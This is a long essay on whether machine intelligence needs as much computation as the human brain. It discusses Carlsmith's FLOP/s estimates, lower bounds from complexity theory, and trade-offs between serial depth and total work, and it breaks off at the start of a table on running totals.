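# Whether Intelligence Requires a Brain's Worth of Algorithmic Work

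## The claim that intelligence takes a brain's worth of computation, and the objection to it

A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of these, and it runs on about 20 watts. Because the brain is the only agreed example of general intelligence, people estimating how much computation an equally capable machine would need have often started with how much a brain performs. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil built well-known forecasts of machine intelligence that way.

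Many such estimates assume that general intelligence needs a certain amount of computation, close to what the human brain does. This can be called the fixed-workload assumption. Critics point out that neurons are slow and the body can spare them little energy, so evolution could only arrive at methods of thinking that work within those limits. Other methods may exist that need less computation, or that achieve more with the same amount, and a computer might be able to run them.

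Both positions appear in the comments on Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), which argues that the brain comes close to the physical limits for a learning machine of its size and energy supply. A commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, replied with a hypothetical image-processing method that takes far fewer total operations than the brain's visual system but must perform them in a sequence of a thousand steps. Evolution would not have found this method because brains are too slow to run it. People recognise a complicated scene in between a tenth of a second and a second, which by Cannell's estimate leaves time for a dozen to a hundred steps.

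Anyone who doubts that such a method exists therefore needs a reason other than its absence from the brain. The commenter considered two, the first being that AI researchers might have found the method by now if it existed. But they took the idea of neural networks from the brain, and he was not sure they would have invented even those without it. The second was that long chains of steps might not help much with images. He found this plausible but was not very confident of it, and he was even less confident that the same was true of reasoning and planning.

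Cannell replied that counts of operations leave out the energy a machine spends on moving data. He also allowed that the brain's need for short delays may conflict with its need to save energy. Delay was the commenter's main concern, and he used the sine function to show how the time allowed determines which algorithms are possible. A programmer who has to deliver the sine of any number within two ticks of a processor's clock must store an enormous table of answers. With ten ticks, the programmer can first subtract whole turns of the circle and store a much smaller table. With two hundred, the programmer can use a formula and no table. (The extra time in this example saves memory; an example that saves operations follows below.) So the commenter would not assume that intelligence requires a set amount of "algorithmic work" similar to the brain's. He did not claim that a method that needs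 less work exists, and thought it hard to say either way.

### Work, depth and operations

An algorithm is a definite procedure that turns an input into an output through elementary operations. Its work is the total number of operations it performs, including those that run at the same time. Its serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. This is also the time the algorithm would need with unlimited processors.

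Two algorithms can do equal work at very different depths. Suppose sixteen friends have sixteen receipts to add up. If one of them adds them all alone, she performs fifteen additions, and each has to wait for the running total, so the work is 15 and the depth is 15. If eight of them add two receipts each, and then four people add those sums in pairs, then two, then one, the group performs 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 additions in four rounds. The work is still 15, but the depth is only 4. The second method suits neurons better because they are slow but numerous.

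The usual unit of work for computers is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures a rate, while work is a total. Writers on this subject easily confuse the two. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an hour does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of work. Neither quantity covers everything a computation needs, since a processor's arithmetic units are left idle when it has too little memory or has to wait for data.

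### Four claims that sound alike

A person who says that intelligence takes a brain's worth of computation may mean any of these:

- Sufficiency: some algorithm that does no more work than the brain achieves general intelligence.
- Necessity: the brain's own way of thinking needs all the work that the brain does, so that a brain which did less would think less well.
- Minimum within the limits: no algorithm that neurons could run, at their speed and on their energy, would do the same job with much less work.
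- Minimum without the limits: no algorithm of any kind, on any machine, would do the same job with much less work.

The fixed-workload assumption sets a lower bound on the computation machine intelligence needs only if the minimum without the limits equals the amount the brain uses. Evidence for the other claims is easier to find, but it does not establish this one.

A printed telephone directory shows why. Suppose it lists a million names in alphabetical order, and a crowd has to find one subscriber's number under a strict rule: each person looks at one entry, once, and everyone looks at the same moment. A million people, each taking one look, are sufficient. All million looks are also necessary to this method, because sending anyone home would leave an entry unread, and no method that follows the rule can use fewer. Without the rule, one person can open the book in the middle, keep halving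 the part that remains, and find the number in about twenty looks. Even allowing just a second round cuts the total to about two thousand looks, because a thousand people can look at evenly spaced entries and another thousand can then read the stretch between the two entries on either side of the name.

The same point in symbols: let W be the work that the brain does, W_L the least work among all algorithms that respect the brain's limits, and W₀ the least work among all algorithms whatever. An algorithm that respects the limits is still an algorithm, so

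W₀ ≤ W_L ≤ W.

Sufficiency implies only that W₀ is no greater than W. Necessity concerns a single algorithm, so it doesn't narrow the range of W₀ any further. If the brain is at the minimum within its limits, then W_L is about equal to W, but W₀ could still be anywhere below both. In the directory example, W and W_L are a million and W₀ is about twenty.

Some people use "necessary" more strongly, to mean that no system could manage with less. In that sense, necessity implies the minimum without the limits, because the two claims are the same. Anyone who makes this claim needs an argument that covers every possible algorithm, and measurements of brains cannot provide one on their own.

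### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith asked more than thirty experts how large W is for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He defined a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. He tried four methods of estimating this number.

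| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes that cross synapses, and each neuron's "decision" to fire | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Moravec's count of edge and motion detections | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | An artificial image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
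| Limit | The energy cost of erasing information | No more than 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Data traffic in a graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Data traffic in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts the events that a working model of the brain would have to reproduce. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. A simple model uses about one FLOP per crossing, but he allows up to a hundred for complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allows another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which gives the same range over 10¹¹ neurons. Learning is a significant uncertainty. He judges that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and direct electrical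 contacts between cells, would add little. The true figure could still be above or below this range. One research group needed such a large artificial network to imitate a single cortical neuron closely that a whole brain of them would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, while a model that could ignore individual neurons might need less than 10¹³.

The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, performs about 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, cells, synapses or energy use. But Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes of light. Networks that predict the retina's actual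 output use ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much computation as he estimated, though they may use more than they need. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith took a network that uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture and assumed that it handles ten pictures a second, as people can. He then made what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the cortex's capacity goes to this kind of classification and how much larger the network would have to be to match a person.

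The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, and about 10¹⁹ if it used ordinary multiplier circuits. These limits are not firm, because a computation can in theory erase very few bits, and the brain's operations need not resemble FLOPs. Carlsmith still thinks the bound probably holds, mainly because biological machinery wastes so much energy. A typical cortical spike dissipates tens of billions of times the minimum needed to erase one bit.

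He discusses the communication method only briefly. It measures how fast the brain moves information and assumes that the brain does a proportionate amount of arithmetic, as a well-designed computer does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasting, bases its estimate on supercomputers. It counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one step along a link in a network, then multiplies the rate of these steps by the ratio of arithmetic to such steps in real machines. The group has not investigated whether brains share that ratio.

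Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under ten per cent. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hour of programming takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, as calculated earlier. That figure covers only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

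The estimate is of how much computation would be enough, which Carlsmith explains with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river can study the only bridge they know of there and work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough. Fewer bricks would also do, but the builder cannot tell from the old bridge how many fewer, because, as Carlsmith puts it, this is looking at an example without deriving the theoretical limits of bridge-building. Similarly, a good estimate of W sets an upper bound on W₀ but not a lower one.

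Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect the true requirement to be lower. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same research, lists constraints on the brain's design that may have made it less efficient: volume, energy, the demands of growth and upkeep, the size of the genome, the speed and reliability of its basic parts, and evolution's inability to start again from scratch. Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers, expected instead that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. If so, a measurement of the brain would be close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith reports this view but says that he did not investigate it.

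### The figure depends on which algorithms count

Carlsmith first assumed that "the brain's FLOP/s" had an agreed meaning he hadn't yet found, but by the end he doubted that it did. In an appendix, he sorts the possible meanings, mainly by the restrictions they place on the algorithm.

With no constraints, any algorithm that performs the tasks counts. This is the plainest meaning and the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the theoretical limits of algorithmic efficiency. Brains and current AI systems give only indirect evidence about those limits.

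A second family of meanings admits only algorithms that resemble the brain, but it is unclear how close the resemblance must be. A program could divide its labour between two hemispheres, as the brain does, yet do everything inside each hemisphere in the most efficient way possible, however foreign to biology. If that counts as brain-like, the answer again depends on the theoretical limits of efficiency; otherwise we need a criterion for excluding it, and Carlsmith found none that was not arbitrary. The same problem arises with human-made chips. Playing the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way" an old 6502 microprocessor does could mean reproducing the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its overall design, and each takes a different number of operations. Simulating a modern graphics chip transistor by transistor would take far more FLOP/s than the chip itself delivers.

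The amount of computation attributed to a brain depends enormously on the level of detail chosen, even when the brain and its thinking are the same. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 figures AI Impacts reproduces, estimated that simulating the brain's spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Including the cells' detailed electrical behaviour would raise this to 10²², and including their metabolism would raise it to 10²⁵.

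A third restriction is to count only findable algorithms, meaning those that some process could produce. The process might be human engineering with specified resources, a training procedure like those of current machine learning, or a search that resembles evolution. Among these options, Carlsmith prefers the number of FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do the tasks will actually use, because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. Estimating that number requires predicting what engineers will do, and neuroscience contributes little to that prediction.

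He also considers ranking a computer by the hardest useful job that a perfect programmer could make it do. This gives the right answer for an ordinary chip, but it is unclear what would count as programming a brain.

Restricting which algorithms count can raise the minimum amount of work or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because each restriction only removes candidates. An estimate that considers only brain-like algorithms therefore doesn't show how much lower the minimum across all algorithms is. Such an estimate would exclude the thousand-step image method from the comment thread, because an algorithm with that structure wouldn't count as brain-like.

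How efficient the brain looks also depends on the task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in the head takes a person minutes and a vast number of spikes, while a computer needs about one FLOP. The brain does far more work here than the task requires, and Cannell agrees that the case for inefficiency is strong where evolution had no reason to prepare the brain. His argument covers tasks such as seeing. He sets aside the efficiency of procedures that people learn or invent, including those they use to discover new physics, which excludes much of what most people mean by intelligence. Carlsmith considers object recognition a fairer test of the brain's potential than arithmetic or board games, and nobody has an example of the brain's inefficiency at tasks like recognition that is as clear as the multiplication example.

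### The objection in four premises

Set out as an argument, the objection to the fixed-workload assumption runs as follows.

1. The brain works under limits that computers do not share, or do not share to the same degree.
2. Those limits exclude some algorithms, which evolution therefore could not have given to brains.
3. Some of the excluded algorithms reach the same performance with less work, or better performance with the same work.
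4. Machines can run those algorithms at an acceptable cost, and people, or the training procedures that people set up, can find them.

If all four hold, the brain's workload is no floor for machines.

Few people dispute that the brain has limits, but it is less clear what those limits mean for a comparison with machines. Another participant in the thread under *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, while aeroplanes burn cheap fuel and cross an ocean far faster. The brain runs on about ten watts (Cannell's figure) because food was scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas an extra 200 watts for a home computer costs very little.

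The second premise should specify which limit ruled out more efficient algorithms. Scarce energy alone counts against the objection. Operations use energy, so a hungry animal benefits from any algorithm that needs fewer of them, and evolution would have favored it. If evolution could not reach such an algorithm, some other limit must have prevented it. One candidate, from the comment thread, is the slowness of neurons. Others, from Carlsmith's list, are the size of the genome and evolution's inability to start over.

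Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The telephone directory example proves that a limit on serial depth can multiply the work of a search many thousands of times, but it proves nothing about vision, language or planning, where long chains of steps may or may not help. Cannell thinks they do not help much, and he argues from convergence. Evolution reached designs that are near-optimal by several other measures, and deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers, is a separate search that has arrived at similar solutions. The commenter called this weak evidence, because two methods that perform about equally well do not rule out a third that beats both, and because the engineers already had the brain as an example when they started. Cannell replied that the engineers did try many other approaches, which did worse.

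Cannell's point about moving data concerns the fourth premise. In a physical machine, reaching distant memory takes more time and energy than reaching nearby memory, and both grow with the size of the memory, though theorists usually count every operation equally. A fast serial processor has to fetch its data from far away, one piece at a time. The brain hardly has to fetch anything, because it stores its memory in the synapses that do the computing. An algorithm that does less work could therefore still use more energy or cost more money. The commenter replied by proposing a machine that uses a large parallel processor for most of the job and a small, fast serial one for the few parts that benefit from long chains of sequential steps. If those parts need little memory, the extra time and energy for fetching data mostly disappear.

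How much the objector has to prove depends on what the objection is for. Showing that the fixed-workload assumption can't be taken for granted requires only that the third and fourth premises be real possibilities, and the commenter claimed no more than that. A forecaster who wants to lower an estimate of how much computation machine intelligence will take needs the premises to be true, and needs some idea of how much they reduce the computation required.

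## Proofs about the least work a task requires

The fixed-workload assumption would be secure if someone proved that no algorithm, on any machine, could match human intelligence with much less work than the brain does. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound. An algorithm gives an upper bound, because it shows that a certain amount of work is enough. The two bounds are close for a few simple tasks but far apart for most.

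Both kinds of bound usually describe how work grows with the size of the input, n, and ignore constant factors. An algorithm of order n² does about four times as much work when the input doubles, whether it takes n² steps or 500n².

### Multiplication

The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers require n² single-digit products. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar at Moscow State University that he thought no method could do fundamentally better. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* recounts that Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, found such a method within a week. Kolmogorov presented it at the next meeting and then ended the seminar, according to lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2019). Kolmogorov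 wrote the paper himself and published it under Karatsuba's and Ofman's names as *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962). Karatsuba learned of the paper when the reprints arrived.

To multiply 12 by 34, the school method finds four products: 1 × 3 = 3, 1 × 4 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8. The 3 counts hundreds, the 4 and 6 together make 10 tens, and the 8 counts units, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. Karatsuba saw that the 4 and the 6 matter only as a sum, and that one product gives the sum:

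(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) − 3 − 8 = 10.

He therefore needs three products where the school method needs four, at the price of some extra additions and subtractions, which are cheap.

The saving compounds for longer numbers because Karatsuba's method can treat each half of a number as a digit, then split the halves in the same way. A 1,024-digit number can be halved ten times to reach single digits. Multiplying two such numbers takes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 products with the school method and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with Karatsuba's, about an eighteenth as many. These counts ignore the additions and the extra digit that some of the sums have. For n-digit numbers, Karatsuba's method needs about n^1.585 products. The additions and bookkeeping still make it slower for short numbers, so the programming language Python uses the school method up to about 630 digits.

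People had used the school method for millennia without finding a faster one, which turned out to be poor evidence that none existed. The commenter on *Brain Efficiency* was cautious for a similar reason about whether AI researchers would have found a better image-processing method by now. But one case doesn't show how often people are wrong to guess that no faster method exists, and people remember this one because it was a surprise.

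Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method in 1971 and conjectured that the minimum work required is of order n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2019), described an algorithm that needs only this much work.

| Method | Growth in steps | For a billion digits, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| School | n² | 10¹⁸ |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | n^1.585 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
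| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | n log n log log n | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | n log n | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The last two methods also replace a large multiplication with many smaller ones, and repeat this at each level. In the 1971 method, every level takes about the same amount of work and the number of levels grows like log log n, which accounts for the extra factor in the table. Harvey and van der Hoeven made each level take slightly less work than the one above it, so all the levels together take only a fixed multiple of the first level's work.

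The size of that reduction depends on a number d, which they choose. Each level takes about 1,728/d times as much work as the one above, so they set d to 1,729. But their procedure applies only to numbers of at least 2 to the power d¹² bits. When d is 1,729, that bit count has more than 10³⁸ digits. For smaller numbers, the algorithm uses an ordinary method. They sketch refinements that would allow d to be 9, but by the same formula the threshold would still be far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They were not trying to produce a practical method. Computer scientists call algorithms like this "galactic" because they are faster only on inputs too large to arise in practice.

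A growth rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much work a task of a given size takes. Carlsmith asked whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for tasks of the size that people handle, and a proof that thinking takes work of order n² would not answer that question without the constant factor.

The lower bound for multiplication is much weaker than the upper bound. Harvey and van der Hoeven write that nobody has proved that multiplication needs more than order n steps, about what it takes to read the two numbers. Their best evidence for n log n comes from a restricted version of the task, in which the algorithm must write each digit of the answer before it reads the next digit of either number. Theorists have proved that every algorithm under this rule needs order n log n steps. Like W_L, this is a minimum within limits, and an algorithm that reads ahead might do better. CNRS, the French research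 agency that employs van der Hoeven, acknowledges in its announcement *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* that proving no faster method exists remains an open problem.

### Multiplying matrices

Artificial neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices using seven multiplications. The standard method uses eight, two for each of the four entries in the answer.

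Suppose the first matrix has a and b in its top row, and the second has f above h in its right-hand column. The top right entry of the answer is af + bh. Strassen computes a(f − h) and (a + b)h, which add up to the same thing:

af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

The entry still takes two products, but each is also used in another entry, and this sharing reduces the total from eight to seven. Shmuel Winograd later proved that six products are not enough, so seven is the minimum for matrices of this size.

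A program can apply Strassen's method to larger matrices by cutting each one into four blocks and treating the blocks as entries. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, dividing the blocks down to single numbers takes 7¹⁰ ≈ 282 million multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion for the ordinary method. But Strassen's method also needs more additions, so it reduces the total by only eight per cent, from about 2.15 billion operations to 1.97 billion. Programmers save more by switching to the ordinary method once the blocks are small.

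Later methods have reduced the growth rate further, and computer searches have found savings for particular small sizes. The methods that are fastest in theory are again of little practical use. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI and statistics, notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programmers use Strassen's method but not the later Coppersmith–Winograd method, which is faster only for matrices too large for present hardware.

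The FLOP counts that researchers usually give for neural networks assume the ordinary method of computing a network's output. Even for a fixed network, such a count is not the least work that would produce the same output.

### Sorting, where a lower bound exists

Suppose a program has to sort five items and can use only comparisons between two items at a time. The items can start in 120 different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sets of results. Some orders must therefore give the same results, so the program cannot distinguish them and needs at least seven comparisons.

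The same argument works for any number of items. A list of n items has n! possible orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n), so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. For a million items, this is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than about 19 million. The proof also covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so none of them could guarantee a much lower number of comparisons.

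This lower bound applies only to algorithms that sort by comparison, however. A teacher with a million exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each paper on one of 101 piles without comparing any two papers. Counting sort and radix sort use this approach and do work of order n. Gwern gives them as examples of how a program can avoid the bound by using advance information about its data.

### Why lower bounds are hard to prove

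Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those that use the input in ways nobody has thought of, while one good algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound. The sorting proof works because its rule lets a program learn about the input only by comparing items, and the prover can count how much information each comparison gives. General computers don't restrict programs to one source of information.

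In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that hard problems are common. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no questions about n bits, and far fewer circuits with few components, so most of the questions must need enormous circuits. But his proof doesn't identify any particular question as hard, and recognising a face or planning a journey could easily be among the exceptions.

Theorists have proved very little about the least work that particular problems require. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Every known method that guarantees the exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Most theorists believe that exponential growth is unavoidable, but nobody has proved even that the work must grow faster than every fixed power of the number of cities. If theorists can't prove this about a problem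 so easy to define, they are unlikely to prove a precise minimum for intelligence, which nobody has defined in a way that a proof could use.

### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a problem where, for any program that solves it in t steps, another solves it in log t steps on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes 1,000. The same applies to the second program, so there is always a faster one. Blum proved that such problems exist for any computable degree of speed-up.

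In *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), Hartmanis and Hopcroft conclude that for some problems, whatever program a very fast computer runs, there is a better program that finishes sooner on a very slow one. The amount of work depends on the program, and these problems have no best program, so it makes no sense to ask how much work they require.

Blum's theorem does little to refute the idea of a fixed workload for intelligence, because it has little bearing on ordinary tasks. Theorists construct the problems it describes specifically to have this speedup property, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that other problems do not have it. On any one input, the improvement has to stop because the number of steps cannot fall forever. The theorem also allows a finite number of exceptions, which could include every input that anyone will ever meet. It does not provide a way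 to find the faster programs either. *Ten Years of Speedup*, by Peter van Emde Boas, surveys this non-effectiveness and other results that followed Blum's.

Matrix multiplication may have a milder form of the property. A reader's comment on the Computational Complexity post cites a proof by Coppersmith and Winograd that no single finite scheme of Strassen's type reaches the lowest possible growth rate. For every such scheme there would then be a slightly better one, though the gains would shrink.

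Marcus Hutter (2000) avoided Blum's theorem by considering only programs that come with a proof that they are correct. He constructed an algorithm that works on any formally described problem by searching through proofs for faster programs. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. The search takes far too long for the algorithm to be practical. The algorithm also doesn't establish the least work a problem requires, since Hutter could write it down without knowing the fastest program for any problem.

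### Legg's theorem on prediction

One theorem seems closer to intelligence because it concerns learning. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. Legg counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He measures the complexity of both sequences and predictors by the length of the shortest program that produces them.

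For any predictor, Legg's proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A new program runs the predictor, outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts, and repeats this forever. The program consists of the predictor's code and a few more instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Any predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

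This is a lower bound on the length of a program. Legg assumes that the predictor has unlimited computing time, and a short program can do an immense amount of work. In one of his examples, the predictor sees n digits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the digits so far, and uses the first of them to predict the next digit. The code is short and never grows, and it can learn any sequence that some program generates reasonably quickly. But after 20 digits, each prediction takes about 4 × 10¹² steps, and after 100 it takes more than 10⁶⁰. A long program can also do very little work, just as finding a number in a thick telephone directory takes only a few looks.

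Legg adds that the argument also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. With those measures, it gives a lower bound on work. A predictor that learns every sequence that some program can generate in t steps per digit must sometimes spend about t steps on a prediction. But people can't learn all such sequences. Ordinary encryption software uses short programs to produce digits quickly, and nobody can predict them without the key. Human intelligence copes with a much narrower range of patterns, and Legg's theorem doesn't establish how much work it takes to predict only those.

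Legg's last theorem shows that, beyond a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. He puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This makes better algorithms harder to find by mathematics alone, but it does not increase the computation needed to run them.

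### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, another set of results about learning and search. Suppose a program sees four pictures, learns whether each of the first three shows a cat or a dog, and has to guess the fourth. If every combination of labels is equally likely, "cat" is right in half of the combinations that fit the first three labels and "dog" is right in the other half, so no method of guessing can be right more than half the time. Under the general theorem for learning, all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible pattern of answers. Under the theorem for search, all search methods that never repeat a trial do equally well, averaged over every possible problem.

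Both theorems measure mistakes and trials, not work. A program that always answers "cat" does as well on this average as an enormous neural network. The average gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of these have no pattern to learn. To succeed in the actual world, a learner must rely on assumptions that suit that world, such as that things close together in a picture tend to belong to the same object. Evolution gave the brain some of these assumptions, and engineers build others into networks. The theorems show that a learner needs such assumptions, but not how much computation it takes to apply them.

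### The argument that complexity theory limits AI

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that machines cannot get far beyond human ability. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued that designing minds probably gets disproportionately harder as the minds get better. If the difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. (The figure presumably comes from the square root of two, about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of two.) Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

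In his reply, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument. He reconstructs it as follows: most tasks that matter belong to classes of very hard problems; agents can solve only small examples of these; the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger examples than the others; and this brings only slightly greater rewards, with small effects in the long run.

Results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but agents can often manage with good answers in typical cases. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and have come within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest route through 1,904,711 cities. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so a problem's difficulty can grow at the same rate for two agents even if one is thousands of times faster or has thousands of times more hardware. Naam's calculation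 assumes a fixed amount of computation. Gwern also points out that an AI could at least copy itself, which would give it a successor just as intelligent.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and calculates that it would therefore win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This argument is about the consequences of intelligence, so it doesn't bear on how much computation intelligence takes, but the points about approximation and constant factors do. The theorems of complexity theory concern exact answers, worst cases and growth rates. If for those reasons they set no useful upper limit on what a machine can do with a given amount of computation, they also don't supply the lower bound that the fixed-workload assumption needs. Gwern concludes that complexity classes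 offer little guidance about the capabilities of either people or AI.

### What a lower bound for intelligence would need

To prove a minimum for intelligence, someone would first have to define the task precisely, including how many mistakes are acceptable, and limit the size of the program or its memory. The limit is needed because everything a person sees and hears in an hour amounts to a finite number of bits, so in principle a table could hold a suitable response to every possible hour. Looking up the response would take little more work than reading the input, which is the same trade of memory for time that the programmer faced with the sine function. Nobody could build the table, since even 300 bits have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. But as long as the definition of an algorithm allows such tables, the minimum work is trivially small.

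If both of these were settled, the proof would still have to rule out every algorithm that fits in the allowed memory, which theorists cannot yet do even for multiplication. So no one has proved that W₀ is close to the amount of work the brain does.

The lack of a proof that intelligence requires a brain's worth of work is little reason to think that a shortcut exists, because the proof would probably be missing whether or not there is one. Most theorists expect that the travelling salesman problem has no fast exact method and that nobody will beat n log n for multiplication, but they have proved neither. Karatsuba's method showed that a shortcut existed for multiplication, and nobody has shown the same for intelligence as a whole.

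## Proofs about trading serial steps for total work

Nobody can prove how much work intelligence takes, but for small, well-defined tasks researchers can compare the least work needed with and without a limit on serial steps. Let W(d) be the least work needed by any algorithm that does a task in at most d serial steps. Raising d can lower W(d) but never increase it. A person recognising a scene has time for a dozen to a hundred serial steps, and a computer has time for hundreds of millions. The objection to the fixed-workload assumption is strong if W(d) is much lower in the computer's range than in the person's.

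### A table of sines

The commenter on Cannell's essay said that a programmer with only two clock ticks to find a sine must store an enormous table of sines. If the program receives the angle as 32 bits, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible angles, and at 4 bytes per answer the table takes up 17 gigabytes. The program can then find any sine with one lookup.

With more time, it can use a formula instead. It first uses the symmetry of the sine to bring the angle x within a quarter turn of zero, and then calculates

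x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880 − x¹¹/39,916,800.

In that range the error is less than one ten-millionth. The quickest way to write the calculation is to compute x², multiply it by the last coefficient, add the coefficient before it, multiply by x² again, and so on until the first coefficient. This takes twelve operations, each of which depends on the previous result, and the program stores only a few constants.

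There are compromises between these two. If the 32 bits record the angle as a fraction of a full turn, the program can split it into a coarse part a (the first 16 bits) and a fine part b, and use the rule

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

It now looks up, multiplies and adds, which takes three steps instead of one. This cuts the memory by a factor of 16,000, to four tables of 65,536 entries that take up about one megabyte in all.

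The enormous table needs less work than the formula, however, because one lookup replaces twelve operations. Limiting this program's depth increases the memory it needs but not its work. Memory and work are separate on a computer, where most of the memory sits idle while the processor reads one entry. They are harder to separate in a brain, which stores data in the same cells that compute. A table made of neurons would need something like one neuron for each entry, and all of them would receive the input. Theorists count work the same way in circuits, which are networks of simple components called gates. Every gate operates once on each input, so the number of gates is the work and the number of layers is the depth.

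### Running totals

Adding up receipts in pairs takes no more additions than adding them one at a time, but it takes more if you also want the running total after each receipt.

Suppose we want the running totals of 1,024 numbers. Going through them in order takes 1,023 additions in 1,023 steps. To finish in the fewest steps, we do many additions at once. We first add to every number the one just before it, which gives sums of two. We then add to each sum the value two places back, which gives sums of four, then the value four places back, and so on. After ten rounds, every place holds the total of everything up to that point. But nearly every round needs an addition at nearly every place, so this method takes 9,217 additions.

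Another method adds the numbers in pairs, finds the running totals of those 512 sums by the same procedure, and then fills in each missing total with one more addition.

| Method | Additions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
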